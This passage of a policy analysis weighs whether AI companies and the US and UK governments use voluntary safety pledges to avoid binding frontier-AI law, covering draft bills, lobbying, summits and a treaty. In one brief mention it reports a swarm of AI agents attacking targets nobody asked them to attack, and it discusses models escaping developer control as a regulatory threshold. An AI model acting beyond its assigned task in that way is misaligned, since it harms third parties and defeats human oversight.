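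OpenAI's proposal is unusually direct evidence for the critics because OpenAI, a Seoul signatory, asked in writing to be spared from law in exchange for voluntary cooperation. Critics usually have to infer that a company hopes for this. OpenAI could answer that federal experts would learn more from willing companies than a state attorney general could by suing them. But a company could withdraw from a voluntary partnership, and the proposal did not replace the state safety duties with binding federal ones.

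In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. According to Bullock, the moratorium would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic lobbied members of Congress to vote against the moratorium. The lobbying angered White House staff when most technology executives were courting the administration.

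In *The New York Times* on 5 June, Amodei sympathised with worries about inconsistent state laws but called a ten-year freeze "far too blunt an instrument", as *In 10 years, all bets are off* reported. He wanted a federal standard requiring frontier developers to publish how they test their models and what they do before release. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published such policies voluntarily. He was asking Congress to make this practice compulsory, whereas OpenAI had offered voluntary cooperation as grounds for relief from state law.

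On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Anthropic can't claim much credit, because the margin was so wide and state officials and child-safety groups had also fought the measure. Its lobbying is better evidence about its motives. Antagonising an administration that can award contracts and restrict exports looks like a costly signal, an act too damaging for an insincere company to imitate. But Albergotti suggests that the benefits may have made up for the damage, because the lobbying made Anthropic look principled to the researchers it wanted to hire and to some future president.

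### The executive order and the White House framework

In December 2025 President Trump tried again without Congress, signing an order that directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to use federal funding to pressure states that kept them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that both Republican and Democratic states kept legislating. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered unduly burdensome.

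The administration's approach changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, in April. Bullock recounts that the White House ordered a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to evaluate models' hacking abilities before release. On 12 June the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Officials had shown that they could stop a model without any AI statute and without first giving the company a formal hearing. The episode influenced what Anthropic asked Congress for later in the year.

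### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The draft is 269 pages long, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). It would create federal safety duties in exchange for three years of preemption.

The draft would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and model cards and to report serious incidents, much as California's SB 53 already does. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for those documents. Bullock considers this a real improvement because a company can satisfy SB 53 by publishing very little. He cites xAI's brief, general framework as an example. Independent auditors would regularly assess whether each developer's safeguards were adequate. The federal Center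 for AI Standards and Innovation would license the auditors and write rules on their conflicts of interest.

The draft would therefore have turned much of the Seoul pledge into law, including some outside judgment of whether a company's framework is any good. It less clearly included the promise to stop. The agency could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but Bullock thinks a developer that met both requirements might not have to act on what the auditor found. The draft also protected whistleblowers only if they reported violations of federal law, so an employee who reported a dangerous but legal project would not be protected.

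In return, states would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Some commentators thought this would remove only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock doubts that courts would read the provision so narrowly. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling certain pork because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state law on children's chatbots if companies could comply only by retraining the model. The draft would also block new state laws on development from 2027 through 2029, as models become more capable.

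Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed but would still do more harm than good as written. He would accept preemption if it removed state rules only where equivalent federal ones replaced them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group objected to the safety duties themselves because it thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

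On 23 July the sponsors introduced the frontier provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill sets audit, reporting and risk-assessment duties that vary with a developer's size. It seems closer to Bullock's trade. Hashim reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that it would override state laws on frontier AI but explicitly spare those on child safety.

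By then the companies were publishing their own legislative proposals. On 10 June Amodei called for mandatory testing for cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated-research risks (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). OpenAI published a blueprint that included evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports and a stronger federal testing centre. In a critique, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) said the blueprint read as a list of obligations but was "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". A company can endorse such duties in good faith and still not face them for years if the institutions that would enforce them don't exist yet.

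### Lobbying and campaign money

In their federal disclosures for 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million on lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. As in Brussels, the totals don't show what a company asked for. Anthropic, for example, lobbied against preemption in 2025 but worked on a preemptive bill of its own in 2026.

Election spending is somewhat more revealing, because political committees usually announce what they want. Leading the Future, a super PAC, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group favours a national framework over separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored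 New York's RAISE Act.

Andreessen Horowitz never signed the Seoul commitments, so its donations can't show that a signatory resisted its own pledge. OpenAI did sign, but Brockman gave his own money, so his donation is evidence about one of the company's most senior people, not proof of company policy. It still fits poorly with OpenAI's statement that it worked constructively with New York's lawmakers on the same law.

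Meta is the simpler case, because it signed the Seoul pledge and funded its political committees itself. In 2025 it set up two committees to back candidates friendly to the AI industry: the American Technology Excellence Project, for state elections across the country, and a separate one for California. The states were then the only American governments passing frontier safety laws, so this spending fits Meta's earlier opposition to SB 1047, but friendly legislators might also be useful to Meta on many other issues.

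Anthropic, another Seoul signatory, announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that opposes Leading the Future's agenda and supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. A company that wanted to avoid all regulation would be unlikely to spend money this way. The donation doesn't show which regulations Anthropic wanted, which became disputed in the autumn.

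### The calls for regulation in September 2026

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the improvement of their models because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and then trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and called on governments to require it of other companies.

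Republican leaders declined to legislate. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies had a corporate responsibility to make AI safe (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). David Sacks, who had designed the administration's hands-off policy, told Amodei to go ahead and slow down, since his company was at the frontier.

This reverses the roles in the safety-washing charge, because politicians cited voluntary action as a reason not to legislate, while a company said it wasn't enough. Sacks was still partly right, because nothing stopped Anthropic from slowing down alone. Amodei would answer, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause, that one company's restraint achieves little while its rivals carry on.

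That month, however, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would also override state AI laws.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to congressional offices. This time most of the critics wanted stricter AI law, and several had been Anthropic's allies.

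Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Hashim reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

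Independent evaluators would check each company's models, but the evaluators could certify themselves and the company could pay them. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could not set standards for the evaluators later. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that a court order against a dangerous model would probably be harder to get than under existing law.

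Hashim thought the draft put Anthropic's business interests ahead of its safety concerns, though he credited it with good provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. He also thought it came from a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted and that now wanted to protect itself. That motive is understandable after the Fable 5 episode, but it also gives the company a reason to constrain the government, and a bill written for that purpose will tend to do so even when the government is right.

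Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the draft put existing proposals into legislative language and left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because its ideas on pacing were too new. Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only if it passed a very strong federal standard, and some members would not vote for a bill without preemption. He promised to revise the preemption provisions so that states clearly kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's capacity to shut down a model.

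Cimino argued that the power to block models was substantial and needed a guard against abuse, but that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever did. He compared it to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that those powers work faster than the comparison suggests, because a court can temporarily restrain a dangerous workplace before the employer has been notified. He wanted the same order for AI, with the model taken down before the case is argued. Cimino said that Anthropic had copied the damage thresholds from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

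The reply on thresholds is weaker than it looks, because California uses its figures mainly to decide what companies must assess and report, while the draft copies them into a test for when the government may intervene. The draft also falls short of the Seoul pledge, whose promise to stop does not depend on disaster being imminent. The draft would have made the pledge's commitments to publish and test enforceable nationwide, but its promise to stop enforceable only in an emergency.

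### Amodei's plan of November 2026

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would be a legal waiting period before a company could use a frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day waiting period, according to Parekh.

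The table compares the plan, as Parekh summarises it, with the draft that leaked six weeks earlier, as Stanciuc, Hashim and Cimino describe it.

| | Leaked draft, October | Amodei's plan, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | A government agency, through a defined administrative process |
| Grounds | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophe | Capabilities that outrun safety and security measures |
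| Stage covered | Release or use | Release and internal training |
| Evaluators | Self-certified, and the developer may pay them | Government agencies or licensed third parties, plus evaluators inside the company |
| State laws | Overrides several kinds of frontier safety law | Leaves states free to go further in most areas |
| Liability | Keeps state common law | Compliance does not shield a company |

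Parekh describes the combined powers as close to a licence to train. The plan addresses most of the objections to the leaked October draft, but that draft was a bill and the plan is only an outline in an essay. An essay can leave open what a judge would have to consider and who could become an evaluator, which were the subject of much of the October dispute.

Other critics suspected Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. On the right, the Patriot Post asked in *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) who would benefit most from the proposed rules. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, had already called Trump a fool for saying no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, noted that Amodei was asking the government to impose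 his own proposals on every frontier company, and that the proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

The capture argument has a plausible mechanism. A company with a large safety staff can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than a smaller competitor, and rules modelled on its existing practices cost it little. Requiring a licence to train models could protect companies that already hold one, much as the Civil Aeronautics Board protected established airlines. Amodei prefers limits based on capabilities to limits on computing power. Capability-based limits would favour whichever company is best at safety research, and Anthropic presumably expects to do well by that measure.

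Several features of the plan count against the charge of regulatory capture. The power to halt training would apply first to the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic. The plan would also still let states add rules and injured people sue, whereas a company hoping to control a friendly regulator would want that regulator to have final authority. The September essay mentions accusations of regulatory capture only as something the company has endured for advocating regulation, which doesn't answer them. The plan's contents are a better defence, if they survive into a bill.

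OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay a few hours after Amodei's. They called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. Parekh observes that the essay included no role for government and no means of enforcement. If the pause was as described, OpenAI gave up something valuable. But the limits it proposed would be another voluntary commitment, so we can infer little from the essay about whether OpenAI would accept an enforceable one.

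### Does asking for a law refute the charge?

A company that asks for a law does not oppose all regulation, but it can still resist an enforceable version of its own pledge by sponsoring a weaker law. Whether its request answers the charge of safety-washing therefore depends on which law it asks for and which laws that one would override.

By that test, OpenAI's March 2025 proposal supports the charge, since it would have replaced state rules with voluntary cooperation. Anthropic's October draft partly supports it. Unlike the moratorium that Anthropic had helped to fight, the draft would have imposed real federal duties, but it would also have made the most demanding part of the Seoul pledge difficult to enforce and removed the states' power to do better.

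Amodei's November plan counts against the charge of safety-washing. A company that dropped its promise to pause because its rivals would carry on should want a law that can stop every company, and Amodei calls for one in the plan. The October draft is much less consistent with that reason for dropping the promise.

A company risks little by calling for strict rules when it expects the president to block them, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any AI bill will have to survive a presidential veto. The leaked draft may therefore be better evidence than the essay of what Anthropic would settle for, because Anthropic wrote it for the lawmakers who might use it and did not expect the public to read it. Cimino defends the draft as a starting point for negotiation with a reluctant Congress, which is plausible given that Anthropic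 wrote it while Republicans controlled both chambers.

That excuse will soon be weaker. Democrats take control of the House and Senate in January 2027, and their leaders have joined the calls for a bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Anthropic has told lawmakers that it will rewrite its draft. If the new version lets an agency halt a training run before a catastrophe is imminent, the company will have turned its November position into a bill that Congress can enact.

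## How the American and British governments moved away from the Bletchley agenda

Britain hosted the Bletchley summit, and the United States arranged the first company pledges. Three years later neither has a national law on frontier AI safety, and critics accuse both of retreating.

People use "retreat" for three different things. A new government can repudiate its predecessor's pledge, a government can drop a pledge of its own, or it can keep the pledge and never pass a law to back it up. Repudiation may be reckless, but it isn't safety-washing, because a government that publicly tears up its predecessor's promise claims no credit for it. A government that drops its own pledge may already have had the benefit, for instance in votes. One that keeps its pledge without legislating can go on collecting credit for years, and can cite the pledge to anyone who asks for a law. (A company gains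 relief from regulation by safety-washing. A government gains relief from the pressure to regulate.)

The Bletchley Declaration left each country free to choose its own policies, so neither government broke it by failing to legislate. Their move away from its agenda is clearer in the later summits and in what each government had promised at home.

### The summits in Paris and New Delhi

The Bletchley summit was a closed meeting about the risks of AI. The fourth summit in the series, held in New Delhi in February 2026, admitted 300,000 people, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). The paper traces how the summits' subject changed between the two meetings.

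| Summit | Main emphasis | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Safety | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety | Signed | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | "Action" | Refused | Refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Adoption and development | Signed | Signed |

In Paris about sixty countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, for almost opposite reasons. The American vice president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech, while a British government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

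Refusing to sign can't be safety-washing, since a government gains no reputation for safety from a pledge it rejects. Critics who consider such declarations empty also can't easily argue that the refusal does much harm to safety.

A year later, the United States, Britain and China all endorsed the New Delhi declaration. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) counts 88 signatories, including international organisations, and Brookings counts 91. The declaration is nonbinding and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that delegates had talked in the corridors about child safety, national security and loss of control, but that these risks "didn't make it to the official outcome".

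That makes Britain's explanation for Paris harder to accept, because a thin treatment of national security would have been a reason to refuse in New Delhi too. Britain made the same choice as the United States at all four summits. Four decisions are not many, and the two governments may have agreed each time, but the pattern fits a wish to stay close to Washington at least as well as the official explanation.

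The companies' promises changed as well. The Seoul commitments had included a promise to stop. At New Delhi, leading developers and several Indian companies promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, and to test their models better in underrepresented languages. Neither promise deals with severe risk, though both could do some good. They also suit companies looking for Indian customers. Anthropic disclosed that week that India had become its second-largest market, and a model that works well in Hindi is easier to sell there. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was still glad to see any commitments, and hoped they would begin a process leading to binding international agreements.

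Investment took up much of the rest of the week. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years, and the conglomerate Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, judged that the summit, like the one in Paris, was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting.

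The British and American retreat explains only part of this shift. India was the first host from the Global South, and many governments there worried less about catastrophic risk than about missing out on the technology or getting systems that did not work in their languages. The signatories still called secure and trustworthy AI "foundational", and Yoshua Bengio presented a new edition of the International AI Safety Report, which discusses dangerous-capability thresholds at some length. But by 2026 a government could sign the main summit text without mentioning the risks that had brought the Bletchley delegates together.

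### The United States since January 2025

In October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Among other things, it told the Commerce Department to make companies training the largest models report their safety test results to the government. This requirement was legally binding because it relied on the Defense Production Act, an emergency statute from 1950, but a later president could cancel it without Congress. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

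Trump openly repudiated the order. Republicans had told voters in their platform that he would repeal it, and he never claimed credit for the safety tests it covered. The repeal could be a serious mistake without being deceptive.

The administration kept some of what it inherited. It dropped "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, but Brookings notes that the renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation still convenes an international network of such institutes. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to prioritize AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient". That guidance covers AI that agencies use and places no general duty on developers that release models to the public.

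At New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI". The next day the declaration appeared with American support. The two positions are compatible, despite the appearance of hypocrisy, because the declaration created no global governance. Brookings reads the endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding international rules. Kratsios also said that regulatory frameworks were a "necessity", and that the administration was working with Congress on a national one.

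Much of his speech was a sales pitch. He urged countries that wanted control over their own AI to build it on American chips, cloud services and models. A government trying to sell its country's technology abroad has good reason both to dislike global rules and to sign a friendly declaration with potential customers. Signing probably earned the United States more commercial goodwill than credit for safety.

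In June 2026 the administration began to intervene in frontier AI itself, with the order setting up voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities and the export directive that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The testing order is soft law for the companies, because they may decline to take part. The export directive was binding, but it concerned one company's model, so other developers can't tell from it which capabilities would trigger another directive. It also gives them good reason to join the formally voluntary tests, because they have watched officials force a rival's product off the market.

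The directive complicates the administration's main argument against regulation, which is that rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up. That worry is reasonable, although Chinese developers have binding rules of their own to follow. But in June the administration accepted considerable harm to a leading American developer because it thought security required it, so it evidently doesn't believe that competition outweighs the case for every restriction. It has resisted restrictions under a general law, which would bind officials as well as companies.

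Repudiation therefore describes American policy well in 2025 but less well since. The Joint Commitment of September 2026 gave Trump a safety pledge of his own, but he continued to oppose federal legislation while his administration tried to override state laws. That combination gives the charge of safety-washing some basis. The charge is still weaker than it would be against a president who had campaigned on AI safety, because Trump has been open about disliking regulation and the pledge's first deadlines have not yet passed.

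### Britain's promised AI bill

Before the 2024 general election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) traces what happened to that promise. In its first King's Speech, which sets out planned legislation at the start of a session of Parliament, the new Labour government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill.

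The reported reasons for the delay changed. In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had put the bill off to align with the Trump administration and feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wanted a broader bill that would also settle a dispute over copyright, which pushed it into a later session. This tied a fairly narrow safety measure to one of the most contentious questions in technology policy, and the government has introduced neither measure, though there can be good reasons to combine two subjects in one bill.

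The same sentence of the manifesto promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, and the government acted on that promise. Parliament and ministers could therefore pass AI legislation in this period. But unlike a frontier bill, the deepfake ban had few opponents and did not depend on the cooperation of American developers.

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in the summer of 2026. His administration soon disbanded the department responsible for AI policy, which prompted an urgent question in the House of Lords (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). But Burnham leads the same party in the same Parliament, so the 2024 promise is still his government's own, and he can't repudiate it as Trump repudiated Biden's order.

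Pressure to legislate grew that autumn. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that the law did not target those who "actually create and shape the systems", and called for immediate action. According to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026), more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a bill banning superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would be beyond human control, but the government replied that this was not the right approach. The government also rejected a legal power to switch off dangerous systems in an emergency. It argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if people could still get it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

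Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, claimed at the Labour conference that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put the claim to John Buyers, a lawyer who specialises in AI, who said Narayan was overstating the position. A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is not the same as a ban. Copyright law also doesn't regulate how dangerous a model is, so a fully licensed model could still be unsafe. Narayan's defence comes nearer than anything else British ministers have said about AI to claiming protection that the government has not provided.

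Narayan took a different position in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but emphasised expertise. He argued that Parliament's early laws on child labour had achieved little until the state appointed four factory inspectors in 1833. He compared the inspectors to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models and employs more than 100 technical specialists.

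Narayan's comparison with the factory inspectors helps his critics more than it helps him. He is right that a law without inspectors is weak, but the factory inspectors were enforcing an Act of Parliament, and the institute's staff, though expert, have no such Act to enforce. In a statement to Parliament the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), he wrote that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own systems. He reported that officials had spent weeks working with the companies and the American government to "retain access" for the institute to models before release. They succeeded, and the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among others, but a regulator with a legal right to inspect would not have had to negotiate for access.

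### The cyber security clause and the Commons report

The government did move towards such a right that month, through a bill already before Parliament. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October ministers proposed a new clause that would extend the bill to AI developers. Smith (2026) explains in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it is based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems, order it to run its own tests, and impose sanctions if it refused.

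Smith opposes the clause, mainly because it would give ministers very broad discretion and because they introduced it so late that Parliament had almost no time to examine it. The complaint about timing is serious whatever one thinks of the complaint about discretion. But the clause is evidence against the charge of safety-washing, because a government that wanted only a reputation for safety would have little reason to seek powers that annoy American companies, and even less reason to do so quietly.

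The clause is also narrower than the manifesto promise. It applies only when an essential service uses a model, and it belongs to a bill about cyber security. As Smith describes it, the clause would not obviously cover a developer that deploys a dangerous model inside its own laboratory, or one whose model helps somebody make a biological weapon. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham acknowledged the bill does not fully address the wider problems of AI.

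On 18 November a committee of MPs set out what was still missing. Seven of the eleven members of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), belong to the governing party, including the chair, Liam Byrne. They found ten gaps:

- Britain has no agreed definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds.
- The government has no statutory power to demand access to a model.
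- Nobody independent has to verify a company's safety claims.
- Controls on training, containment and use inside the company are inadequate.
- Developers need not produce evidence of safety before release.
- They need not report incidents.
- The government can't restrict or halt deployment.
- Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.
- Injured people lack adequate means of redress.
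- Whistleblowers lack adequate protection.

The absence of risk thresholds is embarrassing because Britain was among the governments that agreed at Seoul to develop shared ones. A Conservative government made that promise, but Labour took office six weeks later and has had more than two years to work on the thresholds.

The committee praised the AI Security Institute but warned that, because it depends on voluntary cooperation, it has no guarantee that companies will show it models before release, tell it about incidents, or act when its assessment is worse than their own. The MPs recommended a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside narrower laws for known risks, criminal penalties for misuse, a framework of digital rights and an international convention. They wanted the government to explain how these would fit together, and did not suggest that one AI bill would be enough.

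### International agreement before legislation

Burnham answered on 30 November, three days after an attack disrupted Britain's benefits system. The government believes the attackers used AI tools. He told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported in November than in the previous six months combined. He also read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (Liaison Committee, *Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2026).

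Burnham proposed four guardrails. Humans should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, should check how well developers manage those risks. And AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree these guardrails as a "Manchester Compact" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

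Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed the committee's report. Their content does match, but the committee wanted Parliament to impose the principles on developers, whereas Burnham asked developers to be "transparent and responsible" and offered them the institute's help. When asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation. Business Quarter reports that the government has no timetable for a bill.

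A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further, saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He rejected mandatory outside testing before public release and warned that Britain could lose access to the best American systems if it tightened its rules (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*). Read alongside the October clause, this makes the government's position confusing. Ministers want the power to order tests of models that essential services rely on, but not a rule that every frontier model must pass outside testing before public release.

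### How much leverage Britain has

The British government's best argument is that it has little power over the companies it would regulate. The Commons committee accepts that premise, noting that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models, outside Britain's legal reach. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Perrigo that the two countries "don't really need" others to weigh in. Narayan's account of how the institute kept its access suggests that Britain may also depend on Washington for its testing. After the Fable 5 directive, no foreign government could take that access for granted.

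But Britain has more leverage than Reynolds implied. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although an American company owns it. Any country can also set conditions for selling a product to its own people, as the EU has done. The risk is that companies will keep their best models out. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The EU has a binding AI Act and Britain doesn't, so the difference of four percentage points gives a rough idea of how much an EU-style law might add. The true figure could differ because the EU has other technology laws that can hold up a release, and because companies might find a smaller market easier to leave. Still, the difference suggests that the extra delays and withheld releases would be tolerable,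 and that Britain wouldn't lose access to frontier AI.

Burnham's own evidence weakens the argument too. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) reports the prime minister saying that people in the leading laboratories had told him "intervention is needed". If so, the laboratories seem unlikely to leave the British market over a testing requirement. But these people may have meant a different sort of intervention, and Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about its safety work.

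Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global safeguards but needs the support of the United States and China. The American government has said that it totally rejects global governance, and the text it endorsed in New Delhi was voluntary, so a Manchester Compact that Washington will sign is likely to be nonbinding too. In that case Britain would be delaying a binding national law to wait for a nonbinding international text, even though it can legislate without one and the manifesto never mentioned one as a condition.

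So Britain most resembles a government that keeps its pledge and never legislates. Ministers have not withdrawn their 2024 promise. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said in September that the existing framework might not "always be sufficient". Reynolds has come close to dropping the promise, although binding regulation could still consist of duties to publish safety plans and report incidents.

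Whether this amounts to safety-washing depends on how much credit the government takes. It deserves much of the credit it claims for the AI Security Institute, which does real tests, and the latest budget included another £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence combined. The government's dependence on American companies and on Washington is a better explanation for the missing bill than a plan to look responsible while avoiding law. The charge will be stronger if ministers present the compact as a substitute for the bill. G20 leaders are not due to agree the compact until November 2027, which would leave less than two years to introduce and pass a law before the next general election, due by August 2029.

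## States that offered declarations in place of treaties

Burnham is putting a widely acceptable international text ahead of a binding law. Other governments faced much the same choice when they negotiated a treaty on AI and human rights at the Council of Europe, and again in UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Some governments in each negotiation wanted firm legal limits and others wanted something looser, so their positions are better evidence of what they hoped to avoid than the absence of a national bill.

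### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, on the organisation's website, describes the convention as the world's first internationally binding legal text on AI.

The negotiators disagreed most about whether the treaty should cover private companies. According to press reports at the time, the United States, an observer in the talks, was the main advocate of limiting it to public bodies, and the European Commission was the main opponent of that limit. Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the setting of the negotiations affected how the treaty covers public authorities and private actors.

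The convention that the Council of Europe (2024) adopted was a compromise. Each party must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can do so by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. A government therefore can't ignore these companies altogether, but it decides which measures are appropriate.

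The exemptions are broad. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and national defence is outside the treaty altogether. The convention also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights. The promise to stop made in Seoul applied to development as well as release, so a voluntary pledge covered conduct that the binding treaty mostly exempts.

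The treaty comes closest to a red line in Article 16, which requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could comply by considering a ban and deciding against it. Many of the other duties are similarly qualified. For example, parties must require testing before a system's first use only "where appropriate".

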